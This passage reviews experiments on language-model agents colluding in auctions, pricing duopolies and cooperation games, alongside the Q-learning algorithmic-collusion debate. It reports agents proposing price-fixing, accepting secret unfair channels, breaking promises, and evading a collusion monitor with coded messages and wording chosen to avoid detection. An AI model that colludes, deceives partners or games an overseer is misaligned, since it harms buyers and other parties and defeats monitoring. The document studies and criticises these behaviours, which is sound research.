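The average trade price was $2.81 higher with the channel, a difference just small enough to be due to chance with ten sessions per condition. The price with the channel was only 52 cents above the $90 benchmark. The channel may have made sellers collude, or it may have stopped them from selling too cheaply. Which interpretation is right depends on the benchmark, which is not firm in this auction.

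Prices were higher with the channel, but sellers earned about a quarter less. Profits without the channel varied so much that this difference could also be due to chance. The sellers probably earned less because they held out for high prices and sold fewer lots. By the same estimate, the combined gain of the buyers, who valued each lot at $100, fell from about $980 to $410. Unlike a successful cartel, which takes money from its customers, these sellers mostly prevented trades that would have benefited both sides. They got better at turning high asks into profit towards the end, so a longer auction might have suited them more. Agrawal and colleagues chose 30 rounds because asks and bids sometimes failed to converge in 20, and sessions of over 50 stagnated after they converged.

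### Changing the model, the pressure and the oversight

In the second experiment, the sellers were all GPT-4.1, all Claude-3.7-Sonnet, or a mix of three GPT-4.1 and two Claude. Claude sellers compromised more readily with buyers, and GPT-4.1 sellers coordinated more. The mixed group earned the most, at an average price just below $90, but the differences in profit could easily be due to chance.

The choice of buyer models may affect sellers' earnings as much as a communication channel does. GPT-4.1 sellers with a channel earned $451 when all the buyers were GPT-4.1, and $603 when the experiment also used Claude buyers. That difference is almost as large as the difference between sellers with and without a channel.

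The researchers then added a message to the sellers' prompts in which the company's chief executive warned that management was tracking each agent's average trade price and would decommission agents that failed to maintain healthy margins. Coordination scores were very high from the start, and the average trade price rose to $96.26.

The message also changes the agent's goal, so this is not a clean test of pressure. An agent judged by its average price should hold out for a high price whatever the other sellers do, even if it loses sales. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that, even without colluding, the sellers may have become reluctant to lower prices. Repeating these sessions with the channel off would show how much of the price rise depends on communication between sellers.

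In the oversight experiment, the prompt warned sellers that the exchange was monitoring their messages and would revoke the licence of anyone caught colluding. Another model scored the messages for collusion. The first time it gave the top score, the software added a permanent warning to the prompts and limited all sellers to five characters per message. Sellers openly discussed prices at first and soon triggered the limit. Some kept trying to discuss prices afterwards, with messages such as "wait", a tilde or a downward arrow.

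The average trade price fell to $86.24, slightly lower than with no channel. The warning, the penalty and the loss of most of the channel could each have contributed. Oversight had almost no effect on prices when agents also received the chief executive's message, but it did affect what some agents wrote. One planned to appear open to sharing information "without signaling collusion or price fixing". An overseer that reads only messages could miss coordination by agents that plan their messages with the overseer in mind.

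### How often agents can talk

Agrawal and colleagues' sellers could talk in every round, and an experiment with people suggests that this frequency matters. In *How much you talk matters*, Jun Yeong Lee (2020) had groups of three people compete for 20 rounds in a market where the lowest price won. Nobody could communicate in the first ten rounds, and prices in every group fell until nobody made a profit. After that, members of some groups could text each other before every round, and members of other groups only before every second, third, fourth or fifth round.

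All the groups used the channel to try to raise the price, but only those that could exchange messages before every round kept it high. Someone who studied only the messages would have found attempted collusion in every group, even though customers would have suffered lasting harm in only one of the five conditions.

The same researcher has since repeated the experiment with language models. The dataset, *Bertrand_AI* (Lee, 2026), covers six communication conditions and 240 groups of three sellers, each playing 30 rounds. Half the groups combine Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the other half use three copies of Gemini. The dataset includes every price and message, and a one-sentence reason for each price. Its description gives no results, and no paper analysing the data seems to have appeared yet.

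The results for agents could easily differ from those for people. Between conversations, people may forget an agreement or start to doubt that the others will honour it. An agent whose prompt still includes the last conversation can reread the agreement before every decision. If agents kept prices high for five rounds after each conversation, less frequent communication would protect customers less than it did in the human experiment.

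Communication delays can also affect cooperation. Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata (2026), in *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays*, had agents play a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma and varied the delay. As delays grew, agents began to exploit slower responses without being told to. Very long delays reduced these cycles of exploitation, so mutual cooperation was lowest at intermediate delays.

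### Talk in cooperation games

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of communication between agents sharing a resource. In one scenario, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, they choose their catches privately, see what everyone caught and then discuss it freely. The remaining fish double in number, up to the lake's limit, so each agent can safely take 10 tons a month. If the stock falls below 5 tons, fishing ends for good.

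The researchers removed the discussion for the four models that had kept the resource alive for a full year in more than a tenth of runs: GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Qwen-110B. Overuse, the share of individual catches above the sustainable limit, rose by 22 percent. The paper's wording could mean a relative increase or percentage points. These models' overuse averaged about 24 percent with discussion, so it would have risen to about 29 percent under the first reading and 46 percent under the second. The result probably also overstates how much discussion helps the average model, because the test left out models that had failed even with discussion.

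Discussion may have helped these agents work out a sustainable limit as much as it helped them trust each other. When asked individually how much to take, the models chose a sustainable amount at most 30 percent of the time. In most conversations, they agreed on a limit at or below the sustainable one, so an agent that had worked out the number could share it. In a separate test, Piatti and colleagues added a sentence to each agent's memory saying how much everyone could take before the stock shrank. This made the resource last four months longer on average.

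More recent experiments also find large gains, which depend on which agents receive the messages. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested six models in a public goods game. In each round, five copies of a model receive 20 tokens each and decide how many to contribute to a pot. The pot grows by 60 percent and is split equally, so a player gets back only 0.32 tokens for each one it contributes.

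On average, agents contributed something 59 percent of the time without messages, 70 percent with private messages only, and 92 percent with public messages. Grok 3's rate rose from 4.5 to 95 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 always contributed, even without messages, but its average contribution doubled from 10 tokens to the full 20 with public messages. Qwen Plus reached only 62 percent with both public and private messages, and about a fifth of its messages containing a promise were false.

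Private messages seemed to reduce Gemini 2.5 Flash's cooperation, from 55.5 percent without messages to 31.5 percent, while public messages raised it to 99.5 percent. But another experiment in the same paper, apparently with the same settings, found 96 percent cooperation without messages. Public messages therefore raised cooperation by either 44 percentage points or less than 4, depending on which no-message result is the baseline. Seyedin and colleagues ran each condition five times and did not report how much the runs varied.

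### Honest and deceptive messages

Messages can also help players recover from mistakes. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026), Gemma-3-12B agents played 30 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma while the software reversed a random tenth of their choices. An agent could not tell from the record whether its partner had defected on purpose, but when messages were allowed, the partner could explain. Agents with a neutral persona returned to cooperation after mutual defection 22 percent of the time with messages and 9 percent of the time without them.

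The neutral agents broke only about 1 percent of their promises to cooperate, while agents instructed to deceive broke 84 percent of theirs. The neutral agents' messages gave about half a bit of information about the sender's next choice beyond what the last round already showed, where one bit would fully reveal a choice as unpredictable as a coin toss. The deceptive agents' messages added almost no information.

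In the two-player game, deception hurt the deceptive agent because its partner stopped cooperating. Deception helped in a four-player game where agents either harvest apples for themselves or do cleaning that earns them nothing but keeps the apples growing. Cleaners cannot stop a free rider from harvesting. The table shows the average payoff per round when one deceptive agent joined three benevolent ones.

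| | Silent | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive agent | 3.76 | 7.13 |
| Each benevolent agent | 2.14 | 1.38 |
| Whole group | 10.18 | 11.27 |

Messages raised the group's total payoff but lowered the payoffs of three of its four members. Reporting only the total would have made this look like successful cooperation. In groups that combined benevolent and neutral agents, without a deceiver, messages slightly lowered the total because the agents cleaned too much and left apples unpicked.

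### When agents talk about collusion but do not carry it out

Some of the most striking evidence of collusion comes almost entirely from what agents said. In *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, three buyers and three sellers traded for eight rounds and could send each other private messages. Each agent's instructions were to maximise its profit, and they did not suggest any use for the messages. They also described the agent as "solely" an "execution algorithm", with risk checks handled by another system. This wording may have discouraged agents from considering the law.

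OpenAI's o3 then read the logs and gave agents an "illegality score" out of 10. The table shows how often each model scored 7 or more.

| Developer | Share of games, by model |
|---|---|
| xAI | 75% for Grok 4, 30% for Grok 3 Mini with high reasoning, 19% for Grok 3 without reasoning |
| OpenAI | 62% for o4-mini, 51% for o3, 23% for GPT-4o |
| DeepSeek | 71% for R1, 26% for V3 |
| Anthropic (both without reasoning) | 36% for Claude Opus 4, 32% for Claude Sonnet 4 |
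| Alibaba | 57% for Qwen-3 235B |
| Mistral | 47% for Medium 3 |
| Google | 39% for Gemini 2.5 Pro |

The quoted messages leave little doubt that models from several developers will explicitly propose price-fixing. Sellers suggested minimum prices and took turns winning. But the post doesn't compare prices with and without messages, so it can't show that the proposals made buyers pay more.

The score also covers very different kinds of behaviour. In games where sellers could not message each other, Claude Opus 4 received a 9 for agreeing a price with a buyer: "I'll ask 40, you bid 64, clearing at 52." Such a deal may undermine a sealed-bid auction and shut out other sellers, but it is not a sellers' cartel. The ranking of models is also uncertain, because a model's score could depend on which models it played with. The post cites the same game as evidence against both Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5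 Pro, so different models did play together. The judge, o3, was also one of the models it judged.

Tran and Yu compared what two traders said with what they did in a market where both privately knew an asset's value. Large orders moved the price against the traders, so a cartel would trade less than two competitors would. Each trader could send one message of up to 30 words per period, and the researchers ran 40 sessions of 200 periods in each condition.

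Excluding messages that only reported that the asset was worth nothing, 79 to 84 percent of Qwen3-8B's messages proposed acting together. But over half proposed trading more, with messages such as "Let's coordinate on buying", and only 10 to 24 percent proposed trading less. The traders did trade far more than competitors should, which lowers their joint profit. None of the messages the researchers examined threatened a partner for trading too much, and when the researchers forced one trader to deviate, its partner did not respond.

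The traders in these sessions used enough cooperative phrases to look like a cartel, but they mainly hurt themselves. This result comes from a small model that may not have understood that trading less would be profitable. Mistral-7B, the other model tested, proposed acting together in only 16 percent of its messages. A more capable model might make better plans and threaten to punish anyone who broke them.

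*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) proposes testing whether announcements predict behaviour by comparing how often two sellers make the same move after both announcing it with how often they both make that move anyway. If the two rates are equal, the announcements made no difference. If they differ, that still would not show that anyone was worse off, which requires measuring the buyers' gains separately.

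### Is the channel itself a hint?

Agrawal and colleagues expected capable models to take the presence of a channel between sellers as an "implicit nudge" to collude, although they did not suggest using it that way. Sellers could message only each other, and their clearest common interest was a higher price. Turning the channel on also added two items to each agent's answer form, a plan for its message and the message itself. Sellers therefore had to think about their rivals in every round, which could have changed their asks even if nobody had read the messages.

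In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered agents in two games a private channel to one other player, or private strategic advice. They described the offer as secret and unfair to the other players. Ten of the twelve models accepted almost every time, although they could refuse without penalty. The other two always refused this offer, but often accepted a version that didn't mention unfairness. In games with smaller models, partners who used these tools coordinated against the other players and gained at their expense.

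This design separates the decision to accept a channel from what happens afterwards, but an offer of secret help still suggests that using it is part of the game. The change in wording also affected what the agents knew about the offer, so accepting the neutral version doesn't necessarily show a willingness to harm others.

Two further controls would help determine whether the model was inclined to collude or the experiment suggested it. Researchers could let sellers write messages that the software never delivers. If asks rose as much as with a working channel, the cause would be the invitation to write, not the exchange. Researchers could also show sellers a proposed price in a market bulletin instead of a rival's message, to test whether the number alone changes their asks. A firm that connects its pricing agent to its competitors' agents would create the hint and the channel together,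 so the combined effect is what matters to its customers.

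## Do small differences in format grow when agents interact?

Even when agents can't send messages, each sees the other's choices in its record of the game. A small change in one agent's behaviour can therefore alter the other's next choice, and that response may amplify or cancel the original change. Ye and colleagues call the spread of such a change through a group a "butterfly effect" and have tried to measure it.

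### One persona, three formats

In the ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, Ye and colleagues gave agents a strategic persona written as a short paragraph, a bulleted list or a two-column table. Each agent played either a copy of itself with the same persona or one of four simple programs. Three of the programs always cooperate, always defect or choose at random. The fourth, Tit-for-Tat, cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move. The researchers ran each condition 30 times on each of four models: DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.2.

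Two GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 98.2 percent of the time with the prose persona and 23.0 percent with the list. The table shows how much cooperation between two agents changed, in percentage points. The last two rows give the largest difference between any two versions of the game's description or of the history.

| Change | GPT | Claude | Gemini | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona, prose to list | −75.2 | −77.7 | −35.7 | −1.3 |
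| Persona, prose to table | −1.2 | −14.3 | −36.0 | −7.7 |
| Persona, list to table | +74.0 | +63.3 | −0.3 | −6.3 |
| Description of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| Format of the history | 6.2 | 2.7 | 13.8 | 1.0 |

GPT-5.2's average payoff fell by 1.48 points per round when the format changed from prose to a list. Together with the fall in cooperation, this implies that rounds with one defector became only 5 percentage points more common. The list mostly replaced mutual cooperation with mutual defection, and neither agent gained from it.

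The game's description and the history format mattered less, and Gemini's differences in both rows could be due to chance. But all these tests used the prose persona, so they don't show how much either choice would matter with the list. One description also misleadingly calls cooperation safer and defection riskier, although a cooperator can get 0 points and a defector always gets at least 1.

The results also show a difference that the researchers did not set out to test. Describing the game in moral terms raised GPT-5.2's cooperation by 19.3 percentage points over the standard description, so cooperation under the standard description was at most 80.7 percent. In the persona test, which used the same prose persona and payoffs, cooperation was 98.2 percent. The instructions may explain the gap, since agents were told to maximise their total points in the standard description but were asked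 for "a reasonable action" in the persona test.

### Format or emphasis?

The three personas contain nearly the same ideas but emphasize them differently. The prose version describes a participant "focused on maximizing your long-term payoff" and mentions "staying competitive" only at the end of its last sentence. The list version makes competitiveness a separate instruction, "Stay strategic and competitive", at the same level as the instruction about payoff. In a game where both players gain from cooperating, an agent told to be competitive might reasonably try to beat its opponent instead.

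This could explain Gemini's results, which seem to depend on the wording of the instruction and not on the layout. Gemini's cooperation fell by about 36 points with both the list and the table, which share the reworded instruction, and differed by less than a point between the two formats.

GPT-5.2 and Claude cooperated far more with the table than with the list, which needs another explanation. Both formats contain the same four instructions word for word, but the table adds labels that mark long-term payoff as the "Goal" and competitiveness as the "Style". These labels could lead a model to put payoff first. Testing a list with the same labels would show whether the labels or the layout made the difference.

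The 75-point fall is therefore weaker evidence of sensitivity to formatting alone than it first appears, but it is still a serious problem for measurement because few researchers would expect these edits to turn a cooperative pair into a hostile one.

### Measuring amplification

To find out whether interaction enlarges such effects, Ye and colleagues compare two quantities. The first, S_fixed, is the change in an agent's cooperation rate against each of the four programs, ignoring its sign and averaged over the programs. The second, S_LLM, is the size of the change when two agents play each other. The amplification is

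A = S_LLM − S_fixed.

A positive value means the change had a larger effect between two agents, and a negative value (attenuation) means it had a smaller one. For GPT-5.2, moving from prose to list gives 0.752 − 0.271 = 0.481 (95% confidence interval 0.327 to 0.622).

| Model | Persona change | Against programs | Between agents | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Prose to list | 0.271 | 0.752 | +0.481 |
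| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Prose to list | 0.315 | 0.777 | +0.462 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Prose to list | 0.070 | 0.357 | +0.287 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Prose to list | 0.101 | 0.013 | −0.088 |
| GPT-5.2 | Prose to table | 0.589 | 0.012 | −0.578 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Prose to table | 0.429 | 0.143 | −0.286 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Prose to table | 0.074 | 0.360 | +0.286 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Prose to table | 0.055 | 0.077 | +0.022 |

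The paper's main text emphasises the change from prose to a list, and interaction amplified the effect of this change in three of the four models. With the table instead of the list, interaction attenuated the effect for GPT-5.2 and Claude. The appendix covers 12 comparisons of personas, game descriptions and history formats for each model. Of these 48 results, 9 show amplification, 15 show attenuation and 24 show no detectable difference. On this evidence, interaction sometimes greatly enlarges the effect of a small edit, but usually doesn't.

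The effect of format can depend heavily on the opponent. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that against the program that always cooperates, GPT-5.2 earned 2.00 points more per round with the table than with prose. That is the largest difference possible, so the agents must have defected in every round with the table and cooperated in every round with prose. With the list, they earned 1.46 points less than with the table, which means they defected about 27 percent of the time. But when two agents played each other, they cooperated 97 percent of the time with the table and 23 percent with the list, so testing single agents only against this program would have wrongly singled out the table as the dangerous format.

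(This also makes unreadable answers, which the software records as defections, an unlikely explanation for the list's low cooperation. If the list often garbled replies, its agents should have appeared to defect more against the cooperative program too.)

But the amplification measure doesn't isolate interaction, because the prompts also differ. An agent facing a program is told that its opponent "follows a fixed external policy", while an agent facing another agent is told that the other is a model "with the same prompt framing". The first description could lead an agent to look for a weakness to exploit, while the second could lead it to expect that both will choose alike, in which case cooperating is better. GPT-5.2's behaviour with the table fits this explanation well. Telling agents that they face a copy of themselves when they are playing Tit-for-Tat would separate the effect of the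 description from that of the opponent's responses.

The choice of programs also matters. Only one of the four, Tit-for-Tat, responds to what the agent does, and an agent has little reason, whatever its persona, to cooperate with the one that always defects. Results against Tit-for-Tat alone would be more informative than the average.

### How one defection can change a whole run

As in the memory experiments, a defection that stays in the history can provoke retaliation and then more defection. If a persona leads one agent to defect in round two, most of the moves in the history may be defections by round ten, even though the persona directly caused only the first.

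A simple calculation shows how strong this feedback can be. Suppose each agent defects unprovoked with a fixed probability in each round, and both defect for the rest of the game once either has done so. If the probability is 0.2 percent, agents cooperate 98 percent of the time over ten rounds. If it is 19 percent, they cooperate 23 percent of the time. A 19-point difference in unprovoked defection thus becomes a 75-point difference in the score, about as large as the difference for GPT-5.2.

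The spread between runs also suggests feedback. GPT-5.2's cooperation fell by 75 points, with a confidence interval of 62.0 to 88.3, which implies a standard deviation of about 35 points between runs. If rounds were independent, it would be 13 points at most. Some pairs with the list persona must have cooperated for much of the game while most hardly cooperated at all, so few pairs were close to the average of 23 percent.

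Models can also anticipate this feedback. In a transcript in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), a Gemini agent decides not to defect in the first round because of the "high risk of destroying potential cooperation". The agent expected the game to last four rounds, but with a 75 percent chance of ending after each round, the true average was 1.33. That is too short for the threat of retaliation to make cooperation worthwhile. Still, the same reasoning can reduce differences between personas. If both agents fear a cycle of retaliation, even one with an aggressive persona may cooperate.

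### A simulated social network

Ye and colleagues also simulated a social network in which 100 agents with fixed opinions on AI regulation posted, replied and reposted for 15 rounds. They described each agent either in bullets or in prose. GPT-5.2 chose the same type of action under both formats in 99.7 percent of matched decisions, but directed it at the same agent in only 55.1 percent. Some of the difference in targets would arise even with identical descriptions, because the models' answers are partly random and the agents soon see different posts.

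The change also had a consistent direction. With prose, the share of GPT-5.2 agents' interactions that went to people with other opinions rose by 5.2 percentage points, and the network became less divided. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, prose lowered that share by 7.4 points. As in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the two formats differ in more than layout, because the bullets give an agent's opinion as a number from −2 to 2 and the prose puts it into words.

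Ye and colleagues' sensitivity results changed between their two papers. In May, they found that showing GPT-5.2 agents ten posts instead of five made the network more divided, while making agents active more often had no significant effect. In October, they found that the number of posts made almost no difference, while more frequent activity clearly increased division. Both papers used 30 runs per condition and the same two settings for each choice. The statistical tests differed, but that can't explain the reversal, because the estimated effects changed too. Which choices matter may therefore depend on the configuration, which is a difficulty for the audit scheme they propose.

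### Simulations that changed little

Other simulations have been more stable under rewording. Williams and Hosseinichimeh (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity of Generative Agents*, used a version of ChatGPT from about 2023 to simulate an epidemic in a town of 100 agents. Each day, every agent read how many people had caught the virus and decided whether to stay at home. Changing "knows about" the virus to "is aware of" it had no detectable effect, and neither did changing the agents' names.

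But changing "knows" to "learns" lowered the share of agents going out by about 10 percentage points at the same level of infection. Telling agents that they already had enough savings raised it by about 9 points. These edits arguably change the meaning, and the researchers expected both to matter. The qualitative finding, that agents stayed at home more as infections rose, held under every version.

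If a prompt makes agents in an epidemic more careless, infections rise and more agents stay at home, which counteracts the prompt's effect. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, defection leads to more defection. The epidemic study also compares agents' behaviour at equal infection levels, which removes most of the feedback from the score. It therefore shows that individual decisions were fairly stable, but it isn't a strong test of whether small differences grow.

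In *HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026), agents stand in for the participants in 12 published experiments with people, and mostly don't interact over many rounds. Their score is the probability that the simulated and human data support the same conclusion. The researchers reworded the role, personal details and task instructions, and changed the layout of the details from bullets to running text or an indented block. These changes moved the score by at most 8.8 percentage points, while changing how much background the agents received moved it by more than 32.

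*Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) makes that contrast look less reassuring. It reports a test with the same three wordings, two models and sample sizes. Rewording moved the score by 1.3 to 13.3 points, and changing the agent design moved it by 3.2 to 24.4 points. In one of the four comparisons, rewording had three quarters as much effect as changing the design.

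A small change in wording had almost no average effect in cooperation games. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) compared "Now make your decision" with "Please make your decision now" and found a difference of 0.007 in a measure of how close groups came to the best joint outcome. This is an average over models and games, so it could hide larger shifts in opposite directions.

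The stable cases generally involve edits that barely change the meaning, and outcomes that either average many separate decisions or are pulled back towards a middle level by feedback. Neither condition guarantees stability. In *Read and Ignore* (2026), which studied agents left to choose their own activities, 60 percent of Qwen2.5-7B runs in one scenario stated a need for instructions with the original prompt, compared with 0 percent with one rewording and 100 percent with another. In *MEMO* (2026), five nearly equivalent prompts often reversed the ranking of models in a simplified poker game, where there is no cooperation to break down, though rankings can flip easily when scores are close.

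The studies also use different models, so they can't establish that feedback explains the difference. A better test would put the same personas and models into games with opposite kinds of feedback.

The pricing duopoly probably lies between the epidemic and the Prisoner's Dilemma in how much interaction amplifies small differences. Near the competitive price, a seller that maximises its immediate profit matches about 42 percent of a rival's price change. If a new wording made each seller charge 0.10 less against a fixed rival, two such sellers would settle about 0.17 lower. Agents that give up on high prices after one price cut would produce a much larger fall. The published comparisons of pricing prompts tested agents against each other but not against fixed rivals, so they don't show how much of the effect came from interaction.

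## How was the same doubt tested on simpler pricing algorithms?

Several of the language-model experiments leave the same doubt about whether agents keep prices high because they expect a rival to retaliate or for some other reason, such as having stopped adjusting. A Q-learning algorithm's whole strategy is a table, so researchers can list how it would respond to every possible pair of prices, which nobody can do for a language model. Economists have used such tables to argue over this doubt since 2020.

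A Q-learning algorithm estimates the total profit that would follow from charging each possible price in each situation, with later profit counting for less. The situation is usually the pair of prices from the last period. After each period, the algorithm moves its estimate for the price it just charged part of the way towards the profit it earned plus the discounted value of the highest estimate for the new situation. It mostly charges the price with the highest estimate, but early on it often picks a price at random.

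### A price cut and its aftermath

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had two such learners compete in the standard duopoly with 15 possible prices. The learners could not communicate and were not designed to collude. A session ended when neither learner's preferred price in any situation had changed for 100,000 periods. The average profit index was between 0.7 and 0.9, depending on how fast the learners learned and how much they explored.

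The researchers then ran a forced-deviation test, in which they made one learner cut its price for one period to the level that would earn it the most immediately, then let both follow their tables again. The rival cut its price too, and both prices usually climbed back within five to seven periods. From a starting price of 1.78, the rival dropped to about 1.54, and the deviating firm lost 3 to 4 percent of its discounted profit. More than 95 percent of such cuts reduced the deviating firm's profit.

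Calvano and colleagues interpreted this as punishment followed by a return to cooperation. Two other results supported this interpretation. After a small forced price cut, both learners cut their prices further before raising them again, which would be odd if prices were just drifting back to a stable level. Prices were also close to competitive when the learners had no memory or gave little weight to future profits, as would be expected if retaliation sustains high prices.

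This reading mattered for competition policy because economists don't count every high price as collusion. If the learners had merely failed to find a better price, firms would probably replace them with better software. The same researchers accepted in a 2019 column for the World Economic Forum, *Artificial intelligence, algorithmic pricing, and collusion*, that there would then be "little reason to worry". But better software would not necessarily remove high prices that depend on retaliation, and the learners had reached such prices without the communication that authorities look for. The 2020 paper concluded that the findings "should probably ring an alarm bell".

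### Learners that overlook a better price

In *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022) ruled out the threat of retaliation as a cause of high prices by having the algorithms give future profit no weight. Two firms sold identical products that cost 2 to make, to customers who would pay up to 10. Algorithms that updated only the estimate for the price they had charged still settled on prices well above cost, while those that also calculated what every other price would have earned quickly reached the competitive price, just above cost.

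The first kind of learner can get stuck because it revises only one estimate at a time. Suppose both sellers charge 6 and earn what they expected. If one seller's profit estimate for 5.90 is mistakenly low, nothing prompts that seller to revise it, even though charging 5.90 would win every customer and nearly double the seller's profit. Abada and Lambin (2023) similarly attributed high prices partly to too little exploration.

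Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, found another route to high prices in the Prisoner's Dilemma. While two learners both defect, each earns little, so its estimate of defection's value falls until cooperation looks better. Because both have had the same experience, they tend to switch at about the same time. The researchers call this link between the estimates "spontaneous coupling". It requires no monitoring or punishment, but they still consider it collusion because the outcome looks the same as one that punishment sustains.

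Replying in *Algorithmic collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) distinguished genuine from spurious collusion. Collusion is genuine if a price cut would bring retaliation that makes the cut unprofitable, and spurious if the sellers are missing a chance to earn more. They traced the spurious kind to a way of exploring in which all estimates start far too high and the learner tries one price after another as each earns less than estimated.

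They tested this in a market like that of Asker and colleagues, but with a cost of 1 and a maximum price of 2. Without memory, learners that explored in this way settled on high prices, while those that explored at random almost always settled on 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. With a memory of one period, the random explorers charged high prices only if they were patient, and they responded to forced price cuts by cutting their own prices. The other learners charged high prices even when they cared almost only about the present, and they did not retaliate against price cuts.

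The reply shows that the flaw Asker and colleagues found can't explain all the high prices, but it is weaker evidence of retaliation. In Q-learning, the discount factor δ, which sets the weight on future profit, also affects how quickly new experience displaces old, so changing it alters both the learning and the incentives. Calvano and colleagues had themselves used this point in 2020 to explain why the profit index dropped to 0.16 as δ fell to 0.35, but then rose slightly as δ fell further. The case for genuine collusion therefore depends heavily on what the forced-deviation test can show.

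### The same response to a price rise

Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, observed that price wars also follow when one learner raises its price. A seller has no obvious reason to punish a rival's price increase, which brings it customers. Some learners settled on outcomes worse than competition and punished departures from them.

This doesn't rule out genuine collusion, because a grim trigger strategy can respond to any departure from the agreed price, including a rise. Calvano and colleagues made this point in 2023 in response to an earlier version of the paper, but admitted it was puzzling that algorithms would learn such a response by trial and error.

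### A faulty strategy that passes the test

In *Artificial Collusion*, den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) used a simpler version of the duopoly with only two prices, 1.47 and 1.93, which makes it possible to check every strategy. They constructed a pair of strategies that passes the forced-deviation test without deterring price cuts by both sellers.

Both sellers charge the low price, 1.47, if A alone charged it in the last period. Otherwise, both charge the high price, 1.93. If a researcher forces A to cut its price, both charge the low price in the next period and then return to the high price. Per 100 customers, A gains 3.1 in the first period and loses 11.4 in the second, so the cut doesn't pay if δ is above 0.27.

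A never responds when B undercuts it, so this only looks like punishment and forgiveness. B could charge 1.47 forever and earn 36.8 per period instead of 33.7. The high price lasts only because B never tries this. Forcing B to cut its price would expose the problem in this example. With 15 prices, though, the number of possible strategy pairs has 530 digits, and testing one-period cuts can't rule out a profitable deviation that lasts longer.

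Den Boer and colleagues simulated sellers choosing between two prices and found that 41 percent of pairs learned "win-stay, lose-shift", a strategy that punishes undercutting. A seller using it charges the high price if both sellers charged the same price last time and the low price otherwise. Another 2 percent learned a grim trigger, while 53 percent ended with strategies that were not an equilibrium. Both sellers nevertheless charged the high price about three quarters of the time, so punishing equilibria could not explain all of the high pricing. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) gives more support to the view that punishment keeps prices high, because the most successful algorithms in its simplified market also learned win-stay, lose-shift.

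Den Boer and colleagues also object that the learning takes too long to matter. With a discount factor δ of 0.95, profit after the first 165 periods makes up less than a thousandth of a firm's total discounted profit, but the algorithms need hundreds of thousands of periods to settle. Firms could avoid this wait by training their algorithms in a simulation first, but that would help them collude only if what an algorithm learns with one partner carries over to other partners.

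### New partners and longer deviations

Calvano and colleagues tested this in 2020 by rematching trained learners from different sessions. The profit index fell from 0.85 to about 0.2. As the learners continued to train, it recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) switched learning off before rematching, and prices fell to the competitive level on average. But collusion survived rematching when each algorithm remembered only its own last price. Such an algorithm can't detect a rival's price cut, so it can't respond to one directly.

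In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) applied these tests and several others to the same 1,024 pairs. They trained each pair for two million periods in the standard duopoly and then switched learning off.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Original pairs play on | Average price index of 0.67 |
| Force one agent to cut its price for one period | The rival's price fell in 1,013 pairs, and the cut was unprofitable in 946 |
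| Force one agent to raise its price to the monopoly level | The rival's price fell in 960 pairs, to about 1.51 on average |
| Start from each of the 225 possible price pairs | In 914 pairs, every start led to the same final prices or cycle |
| Match agents from different runs | Average price index of 0.13 |
| Calculate each agent's best plan against its partner | Average gain of 17.5 percent |

The first two results replicate those of 2020. The fourth does too, since Calvano and colleagues had found that 92 percent of sessions returned to the same prices from any starting point. They took this as a sign that the learners restart cooperation after a disturbance. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso instead conclude that a return to the old prices is not evidence of punishment if it follows every disturbance.

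But this doesn't show that punishment is absent, because two sellers using win-stay, lose-shift also return to the high price from any starting point, and their punishment is real. The rematching result is open to a similar objection, because two firms can have a working understanding that a newcomer doesn't share. Even agents from pairs that had settled on the same price reached an index of only 0.14 when rematched. The researchers averaged over all 225 starting points, so the low index mainly shows that the new pairs could not return to a high price.

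The calculation of the best plan is the strongest evidence against deterrence. It holds the partner's table fixed and finds the most profitable sequence of prices, taking the partner's reactions into account. A one-period cut gained an average of 3.5 per 100 customers at first but lost 20.8 afterwards. The partner's response therefore deters that move but not longer plans, which could raise profits for all but 124 of the 2,048 agents. *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* found that an algorithm can also learn by itself to exploit a colluding rival whose strategy stays fixed, using something more complex than a single undercut.

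This appears to conflict with the 2020 results. Calvano and colleagues reported that about half of their sessions reached an equilibrium at the prices actually charged, and that the average learner gave up only 0.2 percent of its possible profit. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier calculation considered only one-step changes, in which case both results can be right. But Calvano and colleagues describe it as a comparison with the best response to the rival's strategy. If that comparison also covered longer plans, the two studies disagree.

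Differences in training might then be responsible, because the 2026 study stopped training after a fixed number of periods and restarted play from random prices every 10,000 periods. In a small sample of five pairs trained until they met the original stopping rule, the average possible gain was still 10.4 percent. Calvano and colleagues have published their code, so someone could settle the question by running the new calculation on 1,000 of the original sessions.

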